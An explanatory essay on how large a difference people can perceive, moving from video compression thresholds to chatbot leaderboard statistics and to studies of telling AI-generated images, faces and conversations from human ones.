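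A smooth curve averaged over many viewers could hide a sudden step in each viewer's perception, if the steps come at different quality levels. In *A JND-based Video Quality Assessment Model and Its Application*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) treat each viewer's answer as partly random, with nearly even odds close to the JND. This fits the smooth psychometric functions found elsewhere, but they assumed the randomness and did not test it.

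### What single observers perceive

Long before VideoSet, Watson and Kreslake (2001), in *Measurement of visual impairment scales for digital video*, had measured individual observers with a forced choice. They mixed an original video with a compressed copy in 21 proportions, so that a mixture contained between 10 and 100 percent of the compression flaws. On each trial, an observer watched two mixtures for seven seconds each and picked the more impaired one. From these choices the researchers estimated how many JNDs separated each mixture from the original, and they fitted this curve:

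JNDs = M × ((x − T)/(1 − T))^Q

x is the share of the flaws present, and M is the number of JNDs at full strength. The curve stays at zero until x reaches T, and Q sets its shape above that point. The next table uses the fitted values for two of the seven observers whose curves Watson and Kreslake printed. The two watched different videos, compressed in different ways.

| Share of flaws present (%) | Observer A (JNDs from original) | Observer B (JNDs from original) |
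|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 50 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 60 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 75 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

The impairment grew almost in proportion to the flaws for observer A, but more than half of it occurred between 50 and 60 percent for observer B. This is better evidence than the staircases that a steady change can suddenly become noticeable, because the observer never had to say whether a difference was noticeable and no anchor moved after each JND. It shows one sudden rise in impairment, where the flaws become visible, followed by smaller and smaller increases.

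Observer B's curve may be based on little more than a hundred trials, which would be too few to show that the person perceived nothing at 50 percent. The formula also allows only one sudden rise. To check it, the researchers estimated a value for each mixture separately, without the formula. These values generally followed the curves, but they were scattered enough that small steps could have gone undetected.

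Later experiments also suggest that where a JND falls depends on the test. Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images*, collected about 440,000 judgments of five images, each compressed by five methods at ten levels spaced about a quarter of a JND apart. People shown a compressed image and the original correctly picked the compressed one 75 percent of the time at the fourth level. When the researchers enlarged the images, doubled the flaws and made them flicker, people did as well near the second level. Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression*, say that screen size, viewing distance and lighting also affect the threshold, and conclude that it has no universally accepted definition.

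They also point out that "JND" can mean either a threshold or a unit on a continuous scale, on which two images may be a quarter of a JND apart.

### Do ratings fall in steps?

In most studies of video quality, people give a rating instead of a yes or no. In *Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score (MOS) and Just Noticeable Difference (JND)?*, Zhu, Amirpour and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods using clips whose JND points were already known. Twenty people watched at home on 55-inch televisions and rated compressed copies against the original, from 5 ("imperceptible" differences) to 1 ("very annoying").

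The researchers placed the first just-noticeable difference (JND) at the compression level where 75 percent of viewers notice nothing. If those viewers give a 5 and the rest give a 4, the average is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 = 4.75. Subtracting another quarter of a point for the second JND gives 4.5. The measured averages at 1080p were 4.79 for the first JND and 4.51 for the second, with the ratings adjusted so that the original scored 5.

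These averages match the prediction well, but they don't reflect how hard it was to tell the copies apart. Ratings at the first JND differed significantly from those of the original in only 10.71 percent of clips, and ratings at the first and second JND differed significantly from each other in only 7.14 percent. The study used the usual significance level of 5 percent, so about 5 percent of clips would pass by chance even if no ratings truly differed. Zhu and colleagues attribute the low figures to the small number of viewers and the closeness of the copies, so the figures don't show that the differences were imperceptible.

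For the same reason, researchers can predict a rating from a JND point but not the reverse. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average rating was 4.64 to 4.93 at the first JND and 4.31 to 4.72 at the second, so a clip rated 4.7 could be at either.

If perceived quality fell in steps, ratings would stay level between JND points. The viewers also rated four copies from between the first and second JND, and average ratings generally declined as compression increased. That suggests perceived quality fell gradually, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to rule out a small step.

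### From compressed video to AI answers

People who use AI models can repeat the staircase procedure without knowing it. They might compare each new release with the last one that impressed them, say "no better" until a release is noticeably better, and then make that release their new standard. This moves the anchor after every JND. If they need a gain of 7 points on Epoch AI's capability index to notice a difference, then at the recent pace of 14 points a year they will report a leap about every six months, even if progress is steady.

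The material probably affects how people judge AI models too. Easy questions may hide the difference between two models much as the tunnel hides compression flaws, so people who ask harder questions would notice an improvement sooner.

These thresholds don't apply to language models. An engineer can raise the QP by one level and leave everything else the same, but a language model has no such setting. A new release may write better code, get more facts wrong and adopt a different tone. There is also usually no perfect original to compare its answers with.

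VideoSet's question would also be useless for text, because two answers to the same prompt nearly always differ noticeably. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) discusses the same problem with images. A blurred photograph obviously differs from a grainy one, but that doesn't settle which is closer to perfect. The guide therefore uses the term "just objectionable difference" when judges compare quality. Judges of AI answers also have to say which is better, and they may split evenly between two obviously different answers if one is more accurate and the other clearer.

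JPEG AI, an image format that uses neural networks, is a halfway case. Its quality can still be adjusted by changing the number of bits per pixel, but it introduces new kinds of flaws. Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression*, collected 96,200 judgments from 459 people on 50 JPEG AI images. They also tested 15 automatic measures of image quality, most of which gave JPEG AI images better scores than images in older formats that looked equally good to people. The study found a smooth decline in perceived quality, but the researchers had fitted a formula that allows no steps.

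Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026) note in *JPEG AIC2026* that neural compression can invent plausible detail that was never in the picture. They compared 36 automatic measures on 9,618 compressed images and found that the measures disagreed more about which image was better when the images were closer in quality. If automatic scores for text behave the same way, they will be least reliable for successive models of nearly equal quality, which human judges also find hardest to tell apart.

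## How large a difference between two language models can people notice?

Public chatbot leaderboards collect people's preferences between two answers. On Chatbot Arena, the best known of these (later renamed LMArena), a visitor types a question and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. The leaderboard calculates each model's rating from these votes.

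One just noticeable difference (JND) is usually defined as a gap that people judge correctly 75 percent of the time, which corresponds to about 191 rating points. A leaderboard with a few thousand votes can detect a gap a tenth as large, which a single user would almost never notice.

### From votes to ratings

The method is much older than chatbots. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, trace it to Thurstone's law of comparative judgment of 1927. The law assumes that a judge picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. If the impressions are independent and vary normally with the same standard deviation σ, then

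P(A preferred to B) = Φ((qA − qB)/(σ√2))

where qA and qB are the average impressions. This is the formula behind the 76 percent in the example of six models, where neighbouring models were one σ apart.

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that gives almost the same curve with simpler arithmetic. Each item has a strength s, and

P(A preferred to B) = sA/(sA + sB)

An item three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three times out of four. To get ratings like those of chess players, leaderboards take logarithms and set each rating to 400 × log₁₀(s), plus a constant. If Δ is A's rating minus B's, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

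expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

This is the Elo scale, on which a 400-point difference means ten-to-one odds. The formula gives an expected score, not a chance of winning, because a tie counts as half a win for each model.

Turning the formula around gives the gap that produces a particular score p:

Δ = 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p))

A score of 75 percent means odds of three to one. The logarithm of 3 is 0.477, so the gap is 191 points. A gap of 100 points gives a score of 64 percent, and a gap of 50 points gives 57 percent.

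Small gaps between successive versions add up. If a company releases four new versions, each 50 points better than the last, every version scores only 57 percent against its predecessor, but the fourth scores 76 percent against the original model.

### How many votes does a small gap need?

A leaderboard can detect a gap well below one JND if it collects enough votes. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, works out how many. The answer depends on the preference margin δ, which is how far the share of votes for the better model lies above one half:

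n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)²/(4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ²

Here n is the number of decisive (non-tied) votes. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 1.28 gives a 90 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Because the margin is squared, detecting half the margin takes four times as many votes.

| Rating gap | Expected score (%) | Margin δ | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4 | 0.014 | about 12,700 |
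| 20 | 52.9 | 0.029 | about 3,200 |
| 50 | 57.1 | 0.071 | 515 |
| 100 | 64.0 | 0.140 | 134 |
| 191 | 75.0 | 0.250 | 42 |

The table's figures apply only when nobody votes for a tie. Ties pull the score towards 50 percent, so when they are common, the better model must win a larger share of the decisive votes to reach the same rating. If a third of votes are ties, a 50-point gap means that the better model wins 61 percent of the decisive votes. About 343 votes would then be enough, 229 of them decisive.

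Lee examined 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each on Chatbot Arena. In six of them, or 17.6 percent, the margin was 0.10 or less, equivalent to a gap of at most 70 points. The median margin in those six was 0.072, so a reliable verdict would take about 500 votes. Most of the other pairs were easy to separate, and the median margin across all 34 was 0.32, or about 265 points, well over one JND. But pairs with a clear difference tend to get more votes, so this sample probably understates how often two models are close.

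Lee also reports margins of 0.10 or less in 14.2 percent of image comparisons (710 of 5,016) and 41 percent of pairs of code-writing models (27 of 66). These figures can't be compared with the one for chat, because Lee required only ten decisive votes per pair. With ten votes, two models a full JND apart would come within 0.10 of an even split 22 percent of the time, and two equal models would fall outside that range 34 percent of the time. So these results don't show that people find code harder to judge than conversation.

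Lee's main warning is that an inconclusive vote is not evidence that two models are equal. Often there were simply too few votes.

### Why one user misses what a leaderboard finds

If a user puts nine questions to two models that are 50 points apart and picks the one that gives the better answer more often, the user will pick the worse model about 33 percent of the time. With 101 questions, the error rate would still be about 7 percent. With a gap of one full JND, the error rate would be only 5 percent after nine questions.

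A user who made ten comparisons a day would need more than seven weeks to collect 515 votes alone. That is about the median time that recent models have led Epoch AI's index, so a better model might well appear before the user finished. A leaderboard can get 515 votes from visitors who each vote once. Each visitor only has to prefer one answer, and doesn't need to notice that one model is better overall.

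Most people don't compare models side by side, but use one for a while and form an opinion of it. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) includes ratings from 150 people who had talked with models from three providers. On average, people rated all three models above the midpoint of every scale. No difference between providers was statistically significant after correction, though the sample was too small to rule out modest differences.

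### Does a split vote mean that people can't tell?

A leaderboard's just-noticeable difference (JND) differs from Weber's because a vote for the lower-rated model isn't necessarily an error. When people compare two weights, one is heavier, and picking the other is an error.

A score of 57 percent could mean that every voter has a 57 percent chance of preferring the better model on every question, as in a test of perception. It could also mean that 57 percent of people always prefer one model's manner and 43 percent always prefer the other's. Or the models could be equally good on six questions out of seven, with one of them obviously better on the seventh. In each case the leaderboard would show a gap of 50 points. But people who always prefer one model's manner would easily notice the difference, and so would someone who mostly asks the kind of question on which one model is obviously better.

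To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need many judgments of the same pair of answers, including repeated judgments by the same person. Chatbot Arena's votes don't provide them. Lee found that over 99.9 percent of questions appeared only once for any given pair of models.

Other evidence suggests that the choice of questions greatly affects how easily differences can be detected. MT-Bench is a fixed set of questions meant to reveal differences between models. When Lee compared votes on the same pairs of models, the results varied about 1.5 times as much from question to question on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench, so differences were easier to detect on MT-Bench with the same number of votes.

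Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, asked 47 people to rate how faithfully ten models' answers to 62 questions matched reference answers written by experts. Eight of the models were statistically equivalent. The researchers tested whether each pair of these models lay within five points of each other on a 100-point scale, and all 28 pairs did, which is stronger evidence of similarity than a failure to find a difference. The other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were at least 28 points closer to the reference answers. But the gap between the two groups ranged from 0 to 73 points depending on the question, so a user's impression could depend heavily on what they asked.

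The eight models may have seemed equivalent partly because of how they were rated. Their average rating was only about 1.8 out of 5, which left little room to rate weaker models lower. A good answer could also get a low rating if it took a different approach from the reference.

People also differ in which models they prefer, especially by age. For HUMAINE, a project at the research-recruitment company Prolific, Petrova and colleagues had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models in conversations on topics they chose themselves. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Younger and older users could therefore disagree about whether a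 new model is an improvement, even if they all clearly notice the difference.

### What does a tie mean?

If a tie meant that the voter could not perceive a difference, ties would be more common between models with similar ratings. The evidence conflicts. In Lee's 34 pairs, the median share of ties was 11.4 percent overall and 21.1 percent among the close pairs. But *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found almost no relationship between rating gaps and ties in 106,000 Chatbot Arena votes among 55 models. Ties were slightly rarer only in the tenth of comparisons with the largest rating gaps.

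Tang and colleagues' sample is far larger, and they identify a different cause of ties. A language model graded 3,000 of the questions, and ties were 37 percent more likely than usual on those it rated very easy and 35 percent more likely on those it rated highly objective. If two models both name the capital of France correctly, a voter who calls it a tie hasn't missed any difference between the answers. Tang and colleagues also found that rating systems predicted votes 0.5 to 3 percent better on average when they ignored ties, which suggests that a tie is often not good evidence that two models are equal.

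HUMAINE's participants compared the models on several qualities and overall. They called 65 percent of comparisons a tie on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10 percent a tie overall. The many ties on safety may be weak evidence of how well people can judge it, since a conversation about cooking or sport seldom tests a model's safety.

The share of comparisons in which participants rated the two models equal on task performance and reasoning ranged from 32 percent among the youngest to 39 percent among the oldest. Only about a tenth of comparisons ended in an overall tie, so people must have picked an overall winner in at least a fifth of comparisons despite rating the models equal at the task. Something else decided those votes, such as tone or the flow of the conversation.

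### Evidence from translation

Researchers in machine translation have long asked how far an automatic score must rise before people agree that a system has improved. Two common scores, BLEU and chrF, compare a system's translation with one written by a person. BLEU counts shared words and phrases, and chrF counts shared runs of characters.

*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic scores with human ratings for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. When two systems differed by 1.79 BLEU points or 1.28 chrF points, people preferred the higher-scoring system in 75 percent of pairs. Agreement between BLEU and the human ratings stayed below 90 percent, even with gaps of six points.

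These figures describe how well a score predicts the average human rating, not what one reader notices, so they aren't JNDs. When the score and the ratings disagree, the score may be wrong. Agreement also depends on which systems are being compared. When two systems differed by 2 BLEU points, the score agreed with human ratings about 90 percent of the time if one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55 percent of the time if the systems were unrelated. If chatbots are similar, a higher test score will better predict which model people prefer when comparing two versions of one company's model than when comparing rival companies' models.

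Two studies that used human judges directly seem to disagree about the threshold. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which introduced a translation model for 200 languages, reports that judges could usually detect a gain of half a point on chrF++, a variant of chrF, and almost always a gain of one point. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, trained the same model further and asked bilingual speakers to compare the old and new translations:

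| Language | Gain (chrF++ points) | Preferred new (%) | Preferred old (%) | Tie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 3.94 | 68 | 8 | 24 |
| Bengali | 1.98 | 20 | 31 | 49 |
| Turkish | 0.91 | 42 | 42 | 16 |
| Polish | 0.41 | 35 | 41 | 24 |

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues describe this as a clear threshold of perceptibility, with gains below two points typically too small to notice. But they acknowledge that one judge and about 50 sentences per language were too few to draw strong conclusions about the smaller gains. Excluding ties, they had about 42 judgments for Turkish, just enough by Lee's rule to detect a margin of 0.25, or one full JND. The 2022 study used 506 sentences for each language pair, so much of the apparent disagreement may come from the number of judgments, not from what readers can perceive.

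### Length and formatting

Even a clear preference doesn't establish that one model is more competent, because people also respond to presentation. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and people compared the chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot wrote which. The longer answer won 72 percent of decisive votes, as often as a model with a 164-point rating advantage would. It won 57 percent when the two answers were nearly the same length and 81 percent when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

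Some long answers are better because they are more complete. To estimate how much of a model's rating comes from style, leaderboards add a term to the Elo formula:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400) × e^(−γz))

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, for example in length relative to their combined length, measured in standard deviations. The weight γ, which the leaderboard estimates from the votes, is how much that difference matters to voters. If γ is zero, the formula is the ordinary one. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) explains that the adjusted ratings estimate what people would prefer if every model wrote in the same style. In 2024, Chatbot Arena published a weight of 0.249 for length, which means one standard deviation of extra length helped an answer as much as about 43 extra rating points. This adjustment, called style control, has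 been the leaderboard's default since May 2025.

In RSI Arena, style control reduced the spread between the best and worst of the ten chatbots from 365 points to 208. The researchers then gave the agents the votes on their own chatbots and three more days to train them. The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 172 points relative to a fixed comparison model, almost one JND, even with style control. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 508.

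Across all ten chatbots, gains in human ratings showed no clear correlation with gains on automatic tests (r = −0.19), although ten chatbots are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. People may have had good reason to prefer the longer answers, since a fifth of the DeepSeek-trained chatbot's original answers had been shorter than 150 characters. But a user who saw only the two versions could easily mistake longer answers for a jump in ability.

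Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, found smaller effects in 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. They estimated the effects of several style features together and controlled for which model wrote each answer. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11 percent higher odds of winning, in vocabulary variety with 17 percent, and in length with 8 percent. The largest of these effects equals only 27 rating points.

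Small effects can still reorder a crowded leaderboard. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all the features they measured, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. On the live site in July 2026, Compar:IA's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

The adjusted ranking is not necessarily a better guide to competence. Across 38 models, the unadjusted ranking correlated with Epoch AI's capability index at 0.72, compared with 0.70 after the researchers adjusted for formatting and 0.64 after they adjusted for everything. Better models may organize their answers better, in which case adjusting for style removes some real quality along with superficial style. Zilinskas and colleagues note that only an experiment that changed the presentation and kept the content fixed could separate the two.

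### Confident errors

Voters may also reward wrong answers. Petrova and colleagues summarize two 2024 studies of this. Hosking and colleagues found that human feedback gives too little weight to factual errors and that assertive wording biases it. Li and colleagues found that people's preferences depend more than those of advanced language models on whether an answer agrees with the user's own position, and less on whether it contains errors. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) concludes that leaderboards based on preference favour answers that seem helpful and do little to ensure they are correct.

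An invented example shows how this could hide a real improvement. Suppose that a careful model is right and an assertive one wrong on 20 percent of questions, and the reverse on 10 percent. On the rest, both are right or both are wrong. The careful model is correct 10 percentage points more often. When only one answer is right, voters spot the error one time in five and vote for the correct answer. In all other cases, they choose at random. The careful model then gets 51 percent of the votes, a lead of 7 rating points.

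If voters who spot no error prefer the assertive model 55 percent of the time instead of choosing at random, it wins 54 percent of all votes and leads by about 26 points on the leaderboard, even though it is less accurate. If a company replaced the careful model with the assertive one, the leaderboard would show an improvement.

More votes would only increase the statistical confidence in the wrong ranking. Without the bias towards assertive wording, the careful model would eventually come out ahead, but establishing its lead would take about 26,000 votes. By the same rule, a test with known answers would need only about 320 questions.

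## What does it show when people can no longer tell AI work from human work?

When people can't tell AI work from human work, the remaining differences are too small or too unfamiliar for those people to use in that test. "Indistinguishable from human" is a threshold rather than a level of quality, so whether AI work reaches it depends on the judge and the test as well as on the AI.

Suppose a judge labels a set of pictures as human or AI, and half are of each kind. If the judge doesn't favor either answer, the share of correct labels is Φ(d′/2), where d′ is the judge's sensitivity to the difference. The last column below uses Lee's rule for counting votes to estimate how many labels are needed to show that the judge isn't just guessing.

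| d′ between AI and human pictures | Right labels (%) | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93 | about 14 |
| 2 | 84 | about 23 |
| 1 | 69 | about 70 |
| 0.5 | 60 | about 270 |
| 0.2 | 54 | about 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 52 | about 6,600 |
| 0 | 50 | no number is enough |

When d′ falls from 3 to 1, the judge's accuracy drops by 24 points, which anyone running the test will notice. A fall from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it by 2 points, which a small study would miss. Once d′ reaches zero, the detection score stays at 50 percent, even if the image generator goes on to draw a wider range of scenes or follow instructions more closely.

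### How long does it take to spot a fake face?

*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to measure realism with the methods of psychophysics. It measured the shortest exposure at which people could tell a generated face from a photograph, with longer times indicating more realistic fakes. The faces came from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to make pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones.

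The researchers used an adaptive staircase, a procedure that adjusts the difficulty after each answer. The first face appeared for 500 milliseconds, followed by four scrambled images, for 30 milliseconds each, to wipe out any afterimage. The viewer answered "real" or "fake" and learned immediately whether the answer was correct. A correct answer shortened the next exposure and a wrong one lengthened it, within limits of 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. After 150 faces, half of them real, the researchers took the most frequent exposure time as the viewer's threshold. Each viewer completed three such blocks, and the researchers averaged the three thresholds.

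A staircase settles where the shortenings and lengthenings cancel out. If a right answer removes 10 milliseconds and a wrong one adds 30, they cancel when

p × 10 = (1 − p) × 30

where p is the share of right answers. This gives p = 0.75, the accuracy that Zhou and colleagues wanted. Their paper gives the steps the other way round, 10 up and 30 down. Applied after every answer, those steps would balance at 25 percent, and since even a guesser is right half the time, every exposure would run down to the minimum. The two numbers have probably changed places in print.

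In a cheaper version of the test, other viewers had unlimited time to label 50 real and 50 fake faces. The table gives the results of both versions for four generators, with d′ calculated from the error rates.

| Generator | Exposure needed (ms) | Fakes taken for real (%) | Real faces taken for fake (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | about 100 | 1.7 | 5.9 | 3.68 |
| BEGAN | about 100 | 6.2 | 13.8 | 2.63 |
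| ProGAN | 364 | 46.2 | 34.4 | 0.50 |
| StyleGAN | 439 | 62.2 | 39.3 | −0.04 |

Each version of the test has a limit beyond which it can't detect differences. The timed test couldn't separate the two weakest generators, because viewers spotted both at the shortest exposure available. The untimed test separated them easily, but it couldn't measure improvement beyond StyleGAN, because viewers already accepted about 61 percent of both real and generated faces as real.

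The two StyleGAN results are hard to reconcile. If people are at chance with unlimited time, no exposure time should bring them to 75 percent accuracy, yet the staircase settled at 439 milliseconds. Practice may explain some of the discrepancy, since viewers in the timed test judged 450 faces and got feedback on each one.

Zhou and colleagues also tested StyleGAN at three points in its training. Viewers' error rate rose from 29.5 percent after 4,000 rounds to 45.9 percent after 9,000 and 50.3 percent after 25,000. The last 16,000 rounds added only about four percentage points. Training usually brings diminishing returns, so the faces may have stopped improving, but they may also have kept improving in ways that viewers couldn't see, and the error rate can't distinguish between the two.

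Those faces, which viewers could not tell from real ones, were 64 pixels wide, about the size of an icon. When the same type of generator, StyleGAN, had learned from photographs 1,024 pixels wide, viewers made errors on only 27.6 percent of faces, a d′ of 1.19. The larger photographs came from a different collection, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Hit rates without false alarms

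US adults correctly identify about 71 percent of pictures from early versions of Midjourney, a popular image generator, but only 54 percent of pictures from models released since 2025 (Das, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Epoch AI).

Both figures are hit rates, but d′ also depends on the false-alarm rate, which here is the share of real photographs that people call AI. If that share is also 54 percent, d′ is zero. If it is 20 percent, d′ is 0.94, nearly as high as for the judge in the first table who gets 69 percent right.

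The change between the two generations of models is easier to pin down. If people judged both against the same real photographs, the false-alarm rate cancels out:

z(0.71) − z(0.54) = 0.553 − 0.100 = 0.45

So d′ fell by 0.45, whatever the false-alarm rate was.

Microsoft's online "Real or Not" quiz is larger and scores people on both real and AI-generated images. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgments by more than 12,500 people, who were right 62 percent of the time. That accuracy corresponds to a d′ of 0.61 if people have no bias toward answering "real" or "AI-generated". People did best with portraits and worst with landscapes. According to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025), the researchers expect the 62 percent figure to overstate people's present ability because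 newer generators are more realistic.

A hit rate can be misleading on its own. In *Distinguishing Human From Machine*, Razak (2026) showed 33 high-school art students twelve artworks, half of them made by AI. The students identified exactly 50 percent of the AI works, which looks like guessing. But they classified 59.8 percent of all the works correctly, so they must have recognised about 70 percent of the human ones. That gives a false-alarm rate of about 30 percent and a d′ of 0.51. The students could tell the two apart to some extent, but were reluctant to call a work AI.

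The survey firm behind Conjointly's *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* found a slightly higher hit rate of 52 percent. Its participants recognised only 49 percent of the real images, though, so their d′ was 0.03. They caught more of the AI pictures than the students did and had almost no ability to tell them from real ones. (Both values come from pooled answers. Pooling people with different criteria usually makes d′ come out lower than it is for a typical person.)

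The same caution applies when the judges are machines. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven chatbot judges identified just three AI participants in 98 tests. This could be because the judges can't tell AI from humans, or because they nearly always answer "human".

### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed a test in 1950 in which an interrogator holds two text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and decides which is which. This is a forced choice, so the interrogator can't call both human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports running this test with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 games of up to five minutes.

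The researchers gave every language model a short instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with some background about the game. In some games they added a persona, telling the model to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

| AI witness | Persona | Interrogator picked it as the human (%) |
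|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36 |
| ELIZA | – | 23 |
| GPT-4o | no | 21 |

The persona raised GPT-4.5's score from 36 percent to 73 percent. That is a gain of about 273 Elo points, well over one just noticeable difference, though the model hadn't changed. If a company had released the two versions a year apart, the public could easily have mistaken the persona for a breakthrough.

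GPT-4.5's 73 percent doesn't show indistinguishability either, because interrogators who couldn't perceive any difference would have picked the machine as the human half the time. An interrogator who reversed every verdict against this model would have been right 73 percent of the time, so people did perceive a difference but misread what it meant. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does.

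LLaMa's 56 percent is closer to what we would expect if people couldn't tell the difference, but it averages two groups. Online workers picked LLaMa as the human in 65 percent of games and undergraduates in 45 percent. With only 108 undergraduate games, their true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 55 percent, so the students may have been somewhat better than chance at identifying the human. They shared a campus with the human witnesses and could ask about it, although Jones and Bergen found that they also did better with most other kinds of question.

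Five minutes is short, so the researchers repeated the test with 15-minute games and 205 other online workers. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. It won 59 percent of its games, while LLaMa won 56 percent and ELIZA won 17 percent. The extra time seems to have made ELIZA easier to identify as a machine but to have done little to expose the language models.

### Different judges, different thresholds

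An even larger study found that people's ability to tell AI from humans was near chance in one conversation test and perfect in another. For *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. They then ran 72,191 tests in which judges had to say whether an answer came from a person or an AI. In most of these tests, the judge saw a single answer or a finished conversation and couldn't ask questions.

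| Task | AI answers called AI (%) | Human answers called AI (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in a picture | 63 | 47 | 0.41 |
| Naming a picture's main colour | 61 | 45 | 0.40 |
| Captioning a picture | 46 | 33 | 0.34 |
| Conversation | 47 | 34 | 0.34 |
| Eye movements over a picture | 50 | 37 | 0.33 |
| Word association | 47 | 42 | 0.13 |

Judges were slightly above chance on every task. Their d′ values were nearly the same for colour naming and conversation, although hit rates alone would have suggested that they were much better at spotting AI in colour naming.

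Zhang and colleagues let judges question a person and GPT-3.5 live through a phone app, and the judges were right every time. They could choose the topic, ask about family or feelings, and provoke the model into admitting that it was an AI program. Differences in typing speed and length also helped, despite the researchers' efforts to hide them. When the model was LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards switched off, judges made some mistakes, but they did better the longer they talked.

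The choice of pictures matters as much as the chance to ask questions. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports a web experiment in which 165 people judged pictures that the researchers had picked for their difficulty, and were right 54 percent of the time. People in a much larger experiment were right about five times in six, according to Kellogg Insight's *When Put to the Test, Are We Any Good at Spotting AI* (2025). In that experiment, which drew 749,828 judgments from 50,444 people, Hullman, Groh and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy depended on how long a picture stayed on the screen, how complex the scene was, what flaws it contained and whether a person had selected it. A newspaper could have reported either result as the state of the art in 2025.

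Pictures and texts that people can't tell apart are often still different, and software can sometimes detect the difference. For the captioning task, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier, a program that sorts texts by their statistical features. Without seeing the pictures, it recognised 83 percent of AI captions and 72 percent of human ones, a d′ of 1.54 compared with 0.34 for people. The classifier had the advantage of training, though. When the researchers gave it only as many examples as people had received in a feedback experiment, people did better on captions. The technology site TechSpot reports that Microsoft's own detector scored 95 percent, compared with about 63 percent for people.

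Which model is the most convincing depends on the judge. Of the models in the conversation task, BlenderBot was the hardest for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier.

### Can people learn to tell?

Training people can move the threshold even when the AI stays the same. Older training taught people to look for flaws such as a malformed ear, which the next software update may remove. Amy Dawel of the Australian National University and her colleagues instead taught people to look at the face as a whole. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportionate and attractive than real ones, and less expressive, distinctive and memorable. Training on these six features almost doubled people's accuracy, according to Macdonald (2026), in *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science*. Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, adds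 that some participants came close to perfect accuracy.

Accuracy almost doubled with training, so if half the faces were real, it must have started near or below 50 percent. People hadn't yet been told what to look for, but a researcher who tested them only before the training would have concluded that they can't distinguish AI faces from real ones.

Training may also work mainly by reducing excessive suspicion. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali and colleagues (2026) gave 32 intelligence analysts half an hour of instruction. Their accuracy rose by 9 points, and most of the gain came from real images, which they recognised 14.2 points more often. If the test used equal numbers of real and AI images, accuracy on AI images rose by only about 4 points. The analysts still became better at telling the two apart, because if they had only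 become more trusting, they would have caught fewer AI images than before.

Brief feedback isn't always enough to teach people to tell AI work from human work. When Zhang and colleagues told judges after each practice trial whether they had been right, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant. However, 33 AI experts recognised AI-written answers better than other judges did, but the two groups did not differ significantly on human-written answers.

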